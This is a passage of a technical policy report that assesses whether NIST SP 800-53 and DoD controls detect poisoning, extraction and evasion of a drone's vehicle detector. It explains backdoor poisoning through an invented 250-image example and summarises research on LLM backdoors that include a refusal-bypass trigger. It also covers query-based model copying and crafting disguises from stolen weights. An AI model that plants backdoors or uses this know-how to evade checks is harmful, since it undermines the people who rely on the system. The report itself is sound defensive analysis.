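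The procedure in SP 800-53A breaks a control's text into separate statements, and the assessor decides whether each one holds. The assessor can examine documents, settings or records, interview the people responsible, or test something by operating it and comparing what it does with what it should do. For SC-28, an assessor might read the drone's encryption settings, ask an engineer which people hold the keys, and remove the storage card from an aircraft and try to read it. The assessment plan determines which methods the assessor uses and how thoroughly, so the same finding can be based on an afternoon of reading or a week of laboratory testing.

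Here, "test" means only that the assessor checks whether the control works. If a control is meant to make a storage card unreadable, it passes when nobody can read the card, even if the detector performs badly against netting.

For a learned model, it helps to grade each control by what it requires someone to find out about the model. SC-28 makes the weights harder to copy for someone who recovers a crashed drone, but it doesn't require anyone to find out whether the detector is robust or very easy to fool.

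CA-8, on penetration testing, allows a program to test the detector but doesn't require it. The organization must carry out penetration tests, at a frequency it sets, on the systems or components it names. A program can name the detector as a component, but it can also meet the control in full by naming only the ground station's network, without anyone trying to hide a truck from the detector.

A control **requires testing** when the program could not meet it without testing the model's weakness. CA-8 would reach this grade if the drone's security plan filled in the control's blank with the detector and required testers, before each release, to try to hide vehicles from it with netting, paint and boards and report the share it still finds. An assessor would then have to record a deficiency if no such report existed. CNSS calls such additions "control extensions" when they appear in an overlay.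 A control's grade can therefore differ between the catalogue and a particular security plan, so an official should check the plan's wording.

### Appendix B of the Tailoring Guide

Few programs will write such wording unprompted. Three sets of documents are meant to help by adapting the catalogue to AI. The one closest to a military program is Appendix B of the Tailoring Guide, which DoD compiled from interviews with its own experts, the ATLAS catalogue, and an earlier analysis of risks in software development and automation. ATLAS draws on attacks observed in the real world and on demonstrations by security researchers, so the threats in Appendix B are not speculative.

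The appendix divides the life of an AI system into four phases: design, development, deployment and monitoring. Each phase has a table of threats with a broad remedy, and a list of controls marked as concerning the infrastructure layer, the model or both. The design list has 15 entries and the monitoring list has five, while the development and deployment lists each fill several pages.

The weak point is the link between threats and controls. For the deployment phase, DoD lists 23 threats, including evasion, model extraction and access to the model's physical environment. It gives one remedy for all of them, which is to secure the operating environment through configuration control, identification, cryptography, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. It then lists controls without saying which control addresses which threat. A program office worried about netting can't tell which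 controls DoD would have it use. Penetration testing, the obvious candidate, is on the list for development but not the one for deployment.

The marks for the model are also hard to take literally. They include controls on passwords and on how users log out, although a detector has no passwords or users. They also include all 33 enhancements to SA-8, which cover general principles of secure engineering. These controls make more sense when applied to the people and computers that handle a model. Read that way, the column is a useful checklist for the contractor's training environment, but it contains much less about the trained detector.

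The lists do not replace the drone's baseline, although they appear under the heading "Baseline", which could mislead a reader who has just read CNSSI 1253. DoD calls them a reasonable starting point rather than a complete analysis. DoD refers weapon system programs to a guide for control systems, but that guide does not supply the missing detail either. Its apparent current version, DoW's *Control systems/OT Security Requirements Guide*, gives organizations higher-level orientation, whereas guides of this type usually explain how to implement controls in a specific technology.

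### MITRE's SAFE-AI

In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) tie threats to controls much more closely. They work for MITRE and also drew on ATLAS. Their report represents MITRE's views and has no official force. They wrote it because NIST had not yet published guidance on securing AI systems and assessors trained on ordinary systems might miss threats specific to AI.

Kressel and colleagues organize controls in a grid. Each row is a threat, and the columns divide a system into its environment, software platform, models and data. Each cell lists the controls that matter for that threat in that part of the system. For the loss of a model, for example, the environment cell includes access enforcement, least privilege and the removal of unneeded functions. In all, they identify 100 controls that AI may affect. They also provide interview questions that assessors can add to their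 plans without changing the rest of the process.

The most valuable column may be the one for residual risk, which is what an authorizing official accepts by signing. Several rows contain frank admissions, such as that none of the controls listed against previously unknown exploits can rule them out, because so many of the ways AI systems fail are poorly understood. Neither the catalogue nor Appendix B describes residual risk threat by threat.

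SAFE-AI is less helpful for the truck. Under physical breaches, it mentions that someone could deceive a classifier by changing the physical scene, for instance with a printed patch. But it puts this attack in the same row as tampering with the place where a program collects its data, and the remedies include technology to detect tampering. That technology wouldn't catch a crew that puts netting on its own truck, because the crew doesn't tamper with the drone. The interview questions can reveal that nobody has measured the detector's weakness, but they can't supply the measurement.

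The report focuses on the Prepare, Select and Assess steps and treats Categorize as largely unaffected by AI. It therefore does not address whether evasion is a loss of integrity.

### NIST's planned overlays

NIST has since begun to fill the gap itself. In August 2025 it published a concept paper for its project, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to comply with the executive order on terminology. NIST plans one volume on method and four on particular uses. The volume on predictive AI is the one relevant to the drone, since NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* counts classification services as predictive.

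An outline of that volume, which NIST (2026) released for a workshop in January, sets out three stages. NIST first maps the attacks in its taxonomy, and the known mitigations, to controls in SP 800-53. It then sets apart the controls that an organization should already have, and finally tailors the rest to particular uses. Each entry will list the identifiers of the attacks it addresses, so a reader could start from an attack such as evasion and find every control that NIST thinks relevant, which isn't possible with Appendix B.

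NIST decides which controls an organization should already have by assuming that the AI system is moderate impact and that the organization has implemented the civilian moderate baseline. This assumption fits the drone poorly because the drone's integrity rating is high and its baseline comes from CNSSI 1253. Some controls that NIST presents as additions for AI may therefore already be in the drone's plan, and a program would have to compare the two lists line by line. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and may revise it.

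The two example uses are civilian. In one, a model analyzes sensor data to predict when equipment will fail and creates work orders. In the other, a model screens job applicants' résumés and predicts which candidates will succeed. The recruitment example is closer to reconnaissance because outsiders control what the model receives without having to break into anything. An applicant decides what goes into the résumé, just as a truck's crew decides what the camera sees. If NIST develops guidance for recruiters on applicants who tailor their résumés to the model, a military program could adapt much of it. In predictive maintenance, outsiders don't ordinarily have this control, because the organization owns the sensors.

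The outline also lists 11 sample controls and marks whether the overlay would change each control's requirement, fill in a blank or only add to the discussion. All 11 get new discussion, and RA-5, on vulnerability scanning, also gets a recommended value for a blank. None gets a new requirement. A program can conclude from the discussion that a control extends to its model, so these changes could move a control from protecting access to allowing testing, but they could not make a test mandatory. The sample is incomplete, and NIST invited suggestions for new controls, so the finished overlay may be stronger.

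No overlay is finished yet. NIST intended to publish drafts of the volumes on method and on predictive AI by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 June. In early December, the project page for NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST planned to complete the whole series in 2027, if it has the resources. Even then, the overlays would not bind a military program until CNSS or the Department of Defense adopted them. CNSS publishes its own overlays as attachments to CNSSI 1253.

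### What Congress has asked for

Congress could make the Defense Department move faster through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy. In the act for fiscal 2026, section 1512 is generally understood to require a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems, and section 1513 a security framework for the companies that supply them. A program citing either section in an authorization package should quote the statute itself, since summaries can be unclear about what is mandatory and for whom.

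It is unclear whether the department has complied. The best public evidence is indirect. The software instruction of September 2026 still relies on the Tailoring Guide for its AI cybersecurity requirements, and it would probably have cited a newer policy under section 1512 if the department had one by then. Even if such a policy exists, a general policy on AI security would not by itself add a control to the drone's baseline. CNSS would have to change its tables or issue an overlay, or the department would have to impose its own requirement.

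The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 was still under negotiation in the autumn. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees on 6 October 2026. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to use the act to protect safety, ethics and legal obligations in military AI. On 8 October, Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026) reported on a Senate bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The bill concerns commercial frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, that the department already uses. It probably would not cover a vehicle detector that a defense contractor trained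 on one program's images.

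## Whether the controls detect poisoned training data or models

The controls in NIST SP 800-53 do more to prevent a model from being poisoned than to detect poisoning afterward. They restrict who can access the training data, record where it came from, and reveal unapproved changes. An assessor could interpret a few of them to include a search for poisoning, but none of the controls most relevant to poisoning requires one. A contractor could therefore deliver a vehicle detector with a backdoor to a drone program, and the program could still pass every check in its security plan.

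### Where poison can enter

DoD describes model poisoning mainly as something done by an attacker who has broken into the training environment, but says it can also happen through the supply chain. A program that buys its detector should worry at least as much about the supply chain, because much of the training material is produced before it reaches the contractor's computers.

**Public or purchased data.** Suppose the drone's contractor collected some images from public websites and bought others. An attacker can poison public images without breaking into anything, by publishing doctored photographs where a collector is likely to find them. The main control here is SR-4, which requires the organization to document, monitor and maintain valid provenance for the systems, components and associated data that it specifies. NIST describes provenance as the chronology of a component's origin,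 development, ownership, location and changes. A good record for a purchased image set would identify the seller and every later change, but it could not establish that the images haven't been poisoned. SR-4 protects access by letting a program use the records to reject sources it doesn't trust.

SI-10(5), which NIST proposes to include in its overlay for predictive AI, restricts inputs to trusted sources, approved formats or both. If a program counts training images as inputs, this enhancement also protects access to them. The base control, SI-10, is less useful because it checks whether inputs have a valid form, such as an acceptable length or range of values, and a doctored photograph of a truck is still a valid image file.

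Contractors who label images have permission to change the labels, so they could poison the data without gaining any further access. SR-6 requires the organization to review the supply chain risks of its suppliers and what they provide. According to NIST, such a review covers foreign ownership, security processes and how well the supplier assesses its own subcontractors. A reviewer can do all this without looking at any labeled images, so SR-6 helps control who has access to the labels but may not detect poisoned ones.

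The enhancement SR-6(1) adds testing or analysis of suppliers' processes, tools and staff. A program can test the labels under this enhancement, but it can also meet the requirement by analyzing documents alone. DoD also marks SR-6(1) for the infrastructure layer only, which is odd because a labeling firm can do far more damage to the model than to the host.

Contractors often start from a model that someone else trained on general images, then train it further on their own images. Kressel and colleagues observe that most organizations that acquire large language models have little or no way to determine the risk of running them. Image models are usually smaller, but their buyers have much the same problem because a file of weights doesn't list the images used to train the model.

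SR-4(3) requires controls to validate that a component is genuine and unaltered. Most of the methods NIST suggests, such as digital signatures and tamper-evident labels, concern the component's identity. NIST also suggests monitoring for performance outside the specification, so SR-4(3) allows testing of the component's behavior but does not require it. SR-5(2) comes closer to requiring it, because the organization must assess a component before selecting, accepting, modifying or updating it. The control's discussion lists backdoors as something to look for and several kinds of testing as possible methods. But the program chooses the method, and a scan for malicious code would be enough, so SR-5(2) does not require testing of the model either. SR-5(2) is missing from DoD's lists for AI, so a drone program may have to add it.

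The catalogue is strongest at controlling access to the training environment. The access control (AC) family limits who can open an account, what each account can do, and whether one person can carry out a sensitive task alone. NIST's draft wording for AC-6, on least privilege, extends the principle from users to models and "pipelines", the automated sequences that prepare data and run training. A pipeline that only needs to read the training images should not have permission to change them.

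CM-3, on configuration change control, requires the organization to review proposed changes, consider their effect on security, and record what it approves. It also protects access. Its enhancement CM-3(2) requires changes to be tested before they become final. The test could check for poisoning, but an ordinary accuracy test would satisfy the requirement. DoD marks CM-3 and CM-3(2) for models, along with CM-5(4), which requires two people to approve certain changes. If that rule were applied to the training set, one employee could not alter the data alone.

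If the program later retrains the detector on video from real flights, all of these poisoning routes become available again, and the enemy can choose some of what the camera records.

DoD lists control SI-20, called "tainting", for models in both development and deployment. Under this control, an organization plants false or traceable data in its own files, such as an invented email address in a customer database, so that it will know if someone steals them. Despite its name, SI-20 can reveal only that the drone's training set has leaked, not that someone has poisoned it. Of the three grades, only "protects access" comes close to fitting, and only against theft. A program that plants decoy images should also make sure that its engineers leave them out when they train the detector.

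### What a cryptographic hash proves

The fingerprint that the drone computes for its files under SI-7 is a cryptographic hash. A hash function H turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. If one pixel changes, the string comes out completely different, and with a sound function it is impractical to construct a second file that has the same string. Let F₀ be the file at the moment when someone recorded its hash, and F₁ the file today. Then, for all practical purposes,

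H(F₁) = H(F₀) only if F₁ = F₀.

A matching hash is strong evidence that two versions of a file are identical, but it does not show that the first version was free of poisoned data. If an intruder changes the training set after the program records the hash, the next check will fail and alert the program. If the intruder changes it earlier, the program will record the hash of the poisoned set, and every later check will pass as long as that set stays unchanged.

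A digital signature also identifies the signer. SI-7(15), for example, requires cryptographic authentication of specified software before installation. But a contractor who doesn't know that a model contains a backdoor will sign it, and the signature will be valid.

It also matters which files the program lists under SI-7, because NIST does not mention training data in its discussion of the control. Three omissions would be easy to make:

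- Image labels are often in a separate file. If the program hashes only the images, someone can change the labels unnoticed.
- If the program hashes each image but not the list of images, someone can add new ones, and all the original hashes will still match.
- If the program hashes the data but not the base model or the training code, someone can corrupt either of those instead.

The best remedy is to compute hashes when images arrive from a seller, when they leave for labeling, when they return, and just before training. This gives a poisoner less time to alter files undetected and lets investigators later tell at which stage a file changed. But labels are supposed to change during labeling, so a different hash at that stage is no reason for suspicion.

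DoD marks SI-7 and several of its enhancements for models, but marks SI-7(6), on cryptographic protection, for the infrastructure layer only. A program has no reason to follow that distinction, since a signed hash is as useful for a weight file as for an operating system. The program should also take the wording of the controls from the current release of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), because NIST revised SI-7(12), on verifying software that users install, in August 2025, six weeks after DoD issued its lists.

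### The drone with 250 poisoned images

Suppose the contractor trains the detector on 50,000 images. An employee of the labeling firm plants the orange-square backdoor by editing 250 of them (0.5%), pasting the square onto truck roofs and deleting the boxes around those trucks. The contractor receives the labeled set, records its hash and trains the detector, which learns the backdoor. The detector still finds 900 of 1,000 vehicles in clean test images. The whole example, including its figures, is invented.

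An assessor who works through the relevant controls might find the following.

| Control | What the assessor finds | Result | Grade for poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-4, provenance | Records trace every image to a known source and to the labeling firm | Pass | Protects access |
| SR-4(3), genuine and unaltered | The delivery matches what the labeling firm signed | Pass | Allows testing |
| SR-5(2), assessment before acceptance | A scan finds no malicious code, and accuracy meets the specification | Pass | Allows testing |
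| SR-6, supplier review | The labeling firm has acceptable owners and documented procedures | Pass | Protects access |
| SI-7, integrity | Hashes of the training set and weights match the recorded ones | Pass | Protects access |
| CM-3, change control | The contractor approved the labeled set and the finished model | Pass | Protects access |
| CM-3(2), testing of changes | The new model does as well on clean images as the old one | Pass | Allows testing |
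| AC-3 and AC-6, access and least privilege | Only people who needed to edit images could do so, including this employee | Pass | Protects access |
| SI-20, tainting | No sign that the training set has leaked | Pass | Protects access, against theft only |

In this example, every finding is true and nobody has cheated the assessor. The program has met its controls, but the detector misses any truck whose crew knows to use the square.

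The clean score can't reveal this. With R again as recall on clean images, let R_s be the share of marked vehicles that the detector finds, and m the proportion of vehicles that carry the mark. The share it finds overall is

(1 − m)R + mR_s.

With R = 0.90 and R_s = 0, this equals 0.90(1 − m). In the clean test, m is 0, so the result is 0.90. If the enemy has marked every truck on a road, m is 1 and the detector finds none of them.

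Test images from the same batch wouldn't reveal the problem and could conceal it. About one in 200 would carry the square, but the employee would have deleted the boxes from those images too. When the detector ignored a marked truck, the scoring software would count the result as correct because it matched the false label. Testers therefore need images labeled by someone outside the labeling firm.

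A person who looked at the training images might well catch this attack. If an inspector draws n images at random, the chance that none of them is poisoned is about

(1 − 0.005)^n.

For 100 images this is 61%, so a quick look would probably miss the poison. For 600 images it falls to about 5%. An inspector who examined that many would find, on average, three trucks with no box around them. Each could pass for an ordinary labeling mistake, and the inspector would have to compare the mistakes to notice that they all involved an orange square. This is not much work for a weapon program, but none of the controls in the table requires it. Inspection also works only if the poison is visible, and a careful attacker would choose something less conspicuous than an orange square.

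### How much poison an attacker needs

Even 250 poisoned images among 50,000 may be enough to matter. The best recent evidence for this comes from language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports three sets of experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

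In the main experiment, the team trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with far more training text for the larger ones. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text at random. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in gibberish, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. To test whether the poisoning worked, the team compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and an increase of 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded.

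The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not prevent the attack.

The second set of experiments tested whether this held for a subtler backdoor. The team continued training a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters on text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training, rather than on their share. The models behaved normally without the trigger and with a similar but different one. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the team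 had inserted it.

The third set is closest to what a defense contractor would do, because it involved fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues taught a chat model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still mattered most. The poisoned model did about as well on standard tests of ability as one fine-tuned without poisoned examples.

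The figure of 250 from the experiment does not carry over to a detector on a drone's camera, even though the invented example also uses it. A poisoned document in the study contained on average 1,680 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, whereas a poisoned image shows one truck. A detector may also train on the same image many times. The orange square has to work from different heights and in different light, while a trigger phrase is the same every time. Some of these differences could lower the number of poisoned images needed and others could raise it, so only an experiment on a particular detector would establish the number for that detector.

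The more general lesson probably carries over, at least as a warning. Program offices should not assume that a small percentage of poisoned data is harmless or that adding clean data will fix the problem. If the contractor enlarged the training set tenfold with clean images, the poisoned share would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%, but the detector would still train on the same 250 poisoned examples. The drone's 0.5% share is also about 3,000 times the poisoned share in the largest language model's training data, although images and tokens are not strictly comparable units.

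Souly and colleagues did not test any method of finding poison, and they called for more work on filtering data and on detecting backdoors in finished models. Their results suggest why a casual search would fail. If a poisoned detector, like their models, responds only to its exact trigger, a tester who tries red circles and yellow stripes could miss the orange square that sets it off. They also cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a language model learned a response that never appeared in its training text, so even reading all the data can't rule out a backdoor. On the other hand, they point out that the attacker has to choose the poison first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model at leisure, though this helps only if someone does the inspection.

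### What access controls accomplish

Despite the drone's case, these controls are useful against poisoning because they restrict the access that most of the routes require. An outsider can't edit the contractor's labels without an account, corrupt the training code without the right to change it, or swap the finished weights without failing a hash check. If 250 examples can be enough, an intruder needs only a short time inside, so it is more important to keep intruders out.

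A military program can also control the sources of its training data more easily than the companies that train large language models, which collect text from the open web, where strangers can write. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of one common training set. A drone contractor with 50,000 images can know where each one came from, and can refuse public images if it has enough of its own.

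*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes a method that scores attacks on learned models partly by what a particular attacker, such as an employee or a customer, can do to the system. For the drone, strict access controls would greatly lower the score for an enemy hacker who wants to alter the training set. They would lower it much less for the labeling employee, who already has access, and hardly at all for someone who plants photographs on a public website.

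Records also help if poisoning is discovered later. Suppose an analyst notices a year later that the detector misses trucks with orange squares. The contractor could use good provenance records and hashes from each stage to find and remove every image the employee handled, train a new detector and identify other models built on the same data. Otherwise, it might have to discard the whole training set.

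DoD holds that trust and integrity in the supply chain can mitigate most threats from acquiring AI, but that realistic testing is needed to make sure. Its confidence in the supply chain is reasonable for intruders but too optimistic for insiders and public data. The call for testing is only guidance, so a program that wants to make it mandatory has to write it into a control. For example, the security plan could extend SR-5(2) to require that, before accepting a detector, the program have a random sample of the training images relabeled, compare the two sets of labels, and report any pattern in the differences. This would make testing mandatory, at least for the data. The people who relabel the sample should not work for the firm that first labeled it.

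## Whether the controls prevent or measure model extraction

Ordinary security controls cover model extraction better than they cover evasion or poisoning, because a model's weights are a file and security staff know how to protect files. The controls are weaker against someone who copies the model by sending it pictures and recording its answers. None of the most relevant controls requires anyone to measure how many answers are needed to make a useful copy.

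An adversary could steal the drone's vehicle detector from a server, recover it from a crashed aircraft, or train an imitation on the detector's outputs for queries. DoD calls such an imitation a "proxy" model and lists training one as a separate threat to deployed AI systems.

### Stealing the weights from a server

The weights are also stored outside the aircraft. The contractor has them on its training computers, and the program office may keep a copy on a server for searching old recordings. DoD also recommends storing models in a secure catalog, where other missions can find and reuse them. Reuse saves work, but each new host gives more people access to the file and adds machines from which someone could take it.

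Access enforcement (AC-3) and least privilege (AC-6) limit who can open the model's weight file. CNSS (2022) adds protections against insiders to the drone's baseline, including AC-2(12), which calls for monitoring accounts for atypical use. NIST selects this control only for high-impact systems, while CNSS requires it at every level of confidentiality and integrity. An analyst's account that suddenly downloads a weight file might well trigger an alert.

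Encryption under SC-28 helps protect model weights when someone steals a disk or backup tape. It helps much less when an intruder has taken over an account with permission to read the weights, because the server decrypts them for that account as usual.

DoD warns that an intruder could also take the training data and use it to create a substitute model. A detector trained on the drone's 50,000 images might share many of the original's blind spots, so the images need much the same protection as the weights. Test results are sensitive too. If testers have recorded which netting hides a truck, an enemy could learn this from their report without having the model. DoD's guidance on disposal sensibly covers the data, weights and test results as well as the hardware.

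All these controls restrict access, and an assessor can check them by ordinary methods, such as trying to open the file from an account that shouldn't have permission.

### Capturing a drone

A reconnaissance drone is most likely to be lost over the territory it is observing. The U.S. Army's *Program Protection* (2014) lists battlefield loss among the risks to advanced technology that programs must manage, along with foreign collection, design vulnerability and supply chain exploitation.

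SC-28 still applies on the aircraft, but the onboard computer must decrypt the weights to run the detector. If it starts without anyone entering a key, the key must be somewhere on board, and whoever recovers the aircraft can look for it. If the computer is still running after a crash, the weights may be readable in its memory. If an assessor removes the storage card from a switched-off drone and can't read it, they have tested only the easiest case for the defender.

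The program could have the ground crew load the key before each flight and keep it only in memory that loses its contents without power. The drone could also erase the key and the decrypted weights when it loses contact, since it doesn't need the detector to fly home. However, a short radio failure would then leave the operator without vehicle boxes for the rest of the flight.

SR-9 requires a tamper protection program for the system or component. NIST's catalogue describes anti-tamper measures as protection against reverse engineering, modification and substitution. For the drone, they might include a sealed enclosure that erases the key when someone opens it. Engineers may thoroughly test how well the enclosure prevents access, but SR-9 doesn't require anyone to examine what an enemy could do with the model after obtaining it.

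A program office could easily overlook this control. Kressel and colleagues show it only in NIST's high baseline. DoD lists it for models in the design phase, which is the right time to choose an enclosure, but an office that consulted only the list for deployed systems would miss it.

The department also has a separate anti-tamper policy, DoDD 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), which assigns responsibilities for protecting "critical program information" and makes the Secretary of the Air Force the department's executive agent for the work. A companion instruction, DoD's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), covers how programs identify that information. The U.S. Air Force implements both in a supplement on technology and program protection, a process that runs parallel to the authorization. An authorizing official who wants to know what happens to a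 captured drone may therefore have to ask for documents from outside the authorization package.

Whether the policy covers the detector depends on how the program judges its value. DoD recommends an intelligence assessment of whether an AI system gives the warfighter a technical advantage, and protection under the two policies if it does. This test is reasonable for a secret radar, where the main fear is that an enemy will build one, but it fits a vehicle detector less well. An enemy may already have a better detector and gain nothing by copying this one, but still gain a lot by learning which trucks it misses. A program that assesses only technical advantage could conclude that an unremarkable model needs no anti-tamper protection. The assessment should also cover what an enemy could hide after studying the model.

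Kressel and colleagues consider the remaining risk to devices in the field to be the same for AI systems as for others. The chance that someone gets hold of a device is the same, but the consequences can differ, because an enemy who captures a model can use it to rehearse against every other drone that carries the same weights.

### Copying the model through queries

Suppose the program's server lets analysts submit images and returns a label and a box for each vehicle. To prevent abuse, it allows each account 1,000 queries a day. (The server and its limits are as invented as the drone.) With k accounts, q queries a day for each and t days, an attacker collects

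N = k × q × t

labeled examples. One stolen account yields 1 × 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 in 30 days, and five accounts yield as many in six. The contractor trained the original on 50,000 images, so the attacker would have 60% as many examples without paying anyone to label them. Each request is one that the account's owner could legitimately have made.

Three controls bear on this route, but NIST wrote all of them with other problems in mind.

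**SC-7(10)** requires an organization to prevent exfiltration, which is the unauthorized transfer of information out of a system, and to conduct exfiltration tests at a frequency the organization sets (text reproduced in Cloudaware's *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration (H)*). A program could meet the requirement by trying to send a dummy weight file out through the server's firewall. The control also allows testing of the model, because a program could count 30,000 answers from the model as exfiltrated information and test for that.

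In its January 2026 outline for predictive AI, NIST moves SC-7(10) toward this second reading. NIST assumes in the draft discussion that ordinary IT methods may prevent exfiltration during training, and that a deployed model needs protection against leaks through use of the application. It warns that leaked information can help an attacker develop more sophisticated attacks, and suggests that how often to test should depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is. But the only tests the draft describes are attempts to make a model reveal more of its training data. That is a concern with a language model that may repeat text it has memorized. A detector that returns boxes is more likely to leak its behavior, and the draft describes no test in which someone uses that behavior to train a copy.

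The outline also records that NIST's moderate baseline does not select SC-7(10), so a civilian agency that follows that baseline has to add it. The drone program should instead check whether CNSSI 1253 selects it for moderate confidentiality. If it doesn't, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's overlay for the most valuable civilian systems is a good precedent for adding it. The overlay, which Kressel and colleagues reproduce, includes SC-7(10), SR-9 and SC-28.

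**AC-23** requires techniques to detect and protect against unauthorized data mining of the storage that the organization specifies. NIST's suggested techniques include limiting the number and frequency of database queries and the types of response. A detector isn't a database, but the same limits slow down someone trying to copy it. AC-23 therefore protects access to the detector if the program names its query service. No NIST baseline includes AC-23, and DoD lists it only for the infrastructure layer during development, when outsiders have the least opportunity to send queries.

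**SI-15 (output filtering)** requires the organization to check that the output of specified software is consistent with the expected content. This can stop a database from returning a whole table when a user should have received one line. But a correct box around a truck is what a detector should return, so every answer an attacker collects will pass. The control is more useful if the program defines the expected content narrowly. For example, it could allow a label and a box but not the model's numerical confidence, which would tell an attacker how close each picture came to a different answer. DoD lists SI-15 for deployed models, and the control protects access to them in this limited sense.

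Kressel and colleagues treat stealing a model and building an equivalent copy as one threat, and rely mainly on access controls to counter both. They concede that information about a model may still escape "through authorized channels during routine use". Public documents can also disclose how a model works. If the contractor has published a paper naming the general-purpose model it trained the detector from, an attacker can start from the same model and will probably need fewer queries to copy the detector.

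Anyone who can read the drone's video signal could bypass the query limit, because the signal carries both the images and the model's answers. At one frame a second, an eavesdropper would collect 30,000 image-answer pairs in 8 hours and 20 minutes. These would be less useful for training a copy than 30,000 selected images, because successive frames look much alike and the eavesdropper can't choose them. The link still needs encryption (SC-8) to protect the model as well as the reconnaissance.

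| Control | Route | What it does | Grade for extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3 and AC-6, access and least privilege | Server, queries | Limit who can open the weights or use the service | Protects access |
| SC-28, information at rest | Server, capture | Makes stored weights unreadable without the key | Protects access |
| SR-9, tamper resistance | Capture | Makes it harder to get the key or weights out of the hardware | Protects access |
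| SC-7(10), exfiltration | Server, queries | Blocks and tests unauthorized transfers | Allows testing |
| AC-23, data mining | Queries | Can limit how many answers an account receives | Protects access |
| SI-15, output filtering | Queries | Can limit what each answer contains | Protects access |

### How many queries make a useful copy

An official who reads that the server allows 1,000 queries a day can't tell whether this is a strict limit. Let n* be the number of answers an attacker needs for a useful copy. The limit delays the attacker by

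t = n* / (k × q) days.

At 1,000 queries a day, an attacker with one account would need three days to extract the model if n* is 3,000 and 300 days if n* is 300,000. The server's settings are the same in both cases, and an assessor would record the same finding.

Experiments on other models can't be used to determine n* for this one, because n* depends on how varied the attacker's pictures are, how much each answer reveals, whether the attacker starts from a similar model, and what the copy is for. An attacker who wants a free vehicle detector needs an accurate copy, while one who wants to hide trucks needs a copy that makes the same mistakes as the original, even if it is worse at everything else.

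For a military program, the second purpose matters more and needs its own measurement. Let g be a copy of the detector f, trained on f's answers. The share of disguises hiding a truck from g that also hide it from f is a better measure than the simplest one, which is how often f and g agree on ordinary pictures. Two models can agree on 95% of ordinary pictures and still react quite differently to netting. If the share of shared disguises is high after 3,000 answers, the daily limit provides almost no defense against evasion.

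The program can measure this more easily than an attacker could, because it can lift its own query limit for the test and collect 30,000 answers in an afternoon. The security plan could extend SC-7(10) to require that, before each release, a tester train copies on 1,000, 3,000, 10,000 and 30,000 answers and report both figures for each. The official could use the results to set the limit and to determine how soon monitoring has to catch a suspicious account. Under AC-2(13), CNSS already requires the organization to disable a high-risk individual's account within 30 minutes of discovering the risk. At 1,000 queries a day, spread evenly, an attacker would collect about 21 more answers in that time, so nearly all of the loss would come before discovery.

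### Why a copy helps an attacker hide trucks

These calculations don't apply if the enemy captures a drone, because the enemy immediately gets the exact weights and the code that prepares each video frame. The enemy can then run the detector without any of this activity appearing in the program's logs. If the enemy's computer can process 20 images a second, it would label 30,000 images in 25 minutes and could label 1,728,000 in a day. Labeling that day's images through one account on the server would take more than four and a half years.

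An attacker who has the weights can also calculate which changes would make an attack more effective. Suppose the attacker wants to design a painted panel that lowers the model's confidence that an image contains a vehicle. With the weights, the attacker can find out in a single calculation how a small change to each pixel in the panel would affect that confidence. Without them, the attacker could estimate these effects by changing one pixel at a time and querying the model again, provided that the service reports its confidence. For a gray panel of 100 by 100 pixels, this takes 10,001 queries, or just over ten days at 1,000 a day, and the attacker would have to repeat it after each adjustment. More efficient methods exist, but having the weights is still a large advantage. The software is also easy to get. Kressel and colleagues name three research libraries, CleverHans, the Adversarial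 Robustness Toolbox and Foolbox, that an adversary could use as weapons.

A truck crew without a copy of the detection model has hardly any way to learn from its attempts to hide. It can put up netting and wait for a drone to pass, but it can't see whether a box appeared around the truck on the operator's screen. With a stolen copy, the crew can photograph the truck under many kinds of netting, test the photos on the model, and use only the netting that hides the truck best. The crew would then know how the model responds to those photos, but it would still be uncertain about the physical scene.

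Protecting the weights therefore delays evasion but does not make the detector any harder to fool. An enemy without a copy can train a detector on its own photographs and find disguises that defeat that detector, some of which may also work against the drone. Because this drone flies where the enemy may recover it, it is prudent to assume, when testing its resistance to netting, that the truck's crew already has the weights.

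## Whether the controls measure weakness to evasion

None of the controls that DoD lists for AI systems requires anyone to measure how easily an enemy can hide a vehicle from the drone's detector. The closest control in NIST SP 800-53 is SA-15(1), on quality metrics, but it isn't on DoD's lists, and it lets the program choose what to measure. An authorizing official could therefore receive a complete package for the drone without learning R_D, the share of vehicles that the detector still finds whatever their crews do to hide them.

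### How an attacker makes an evasion pattern

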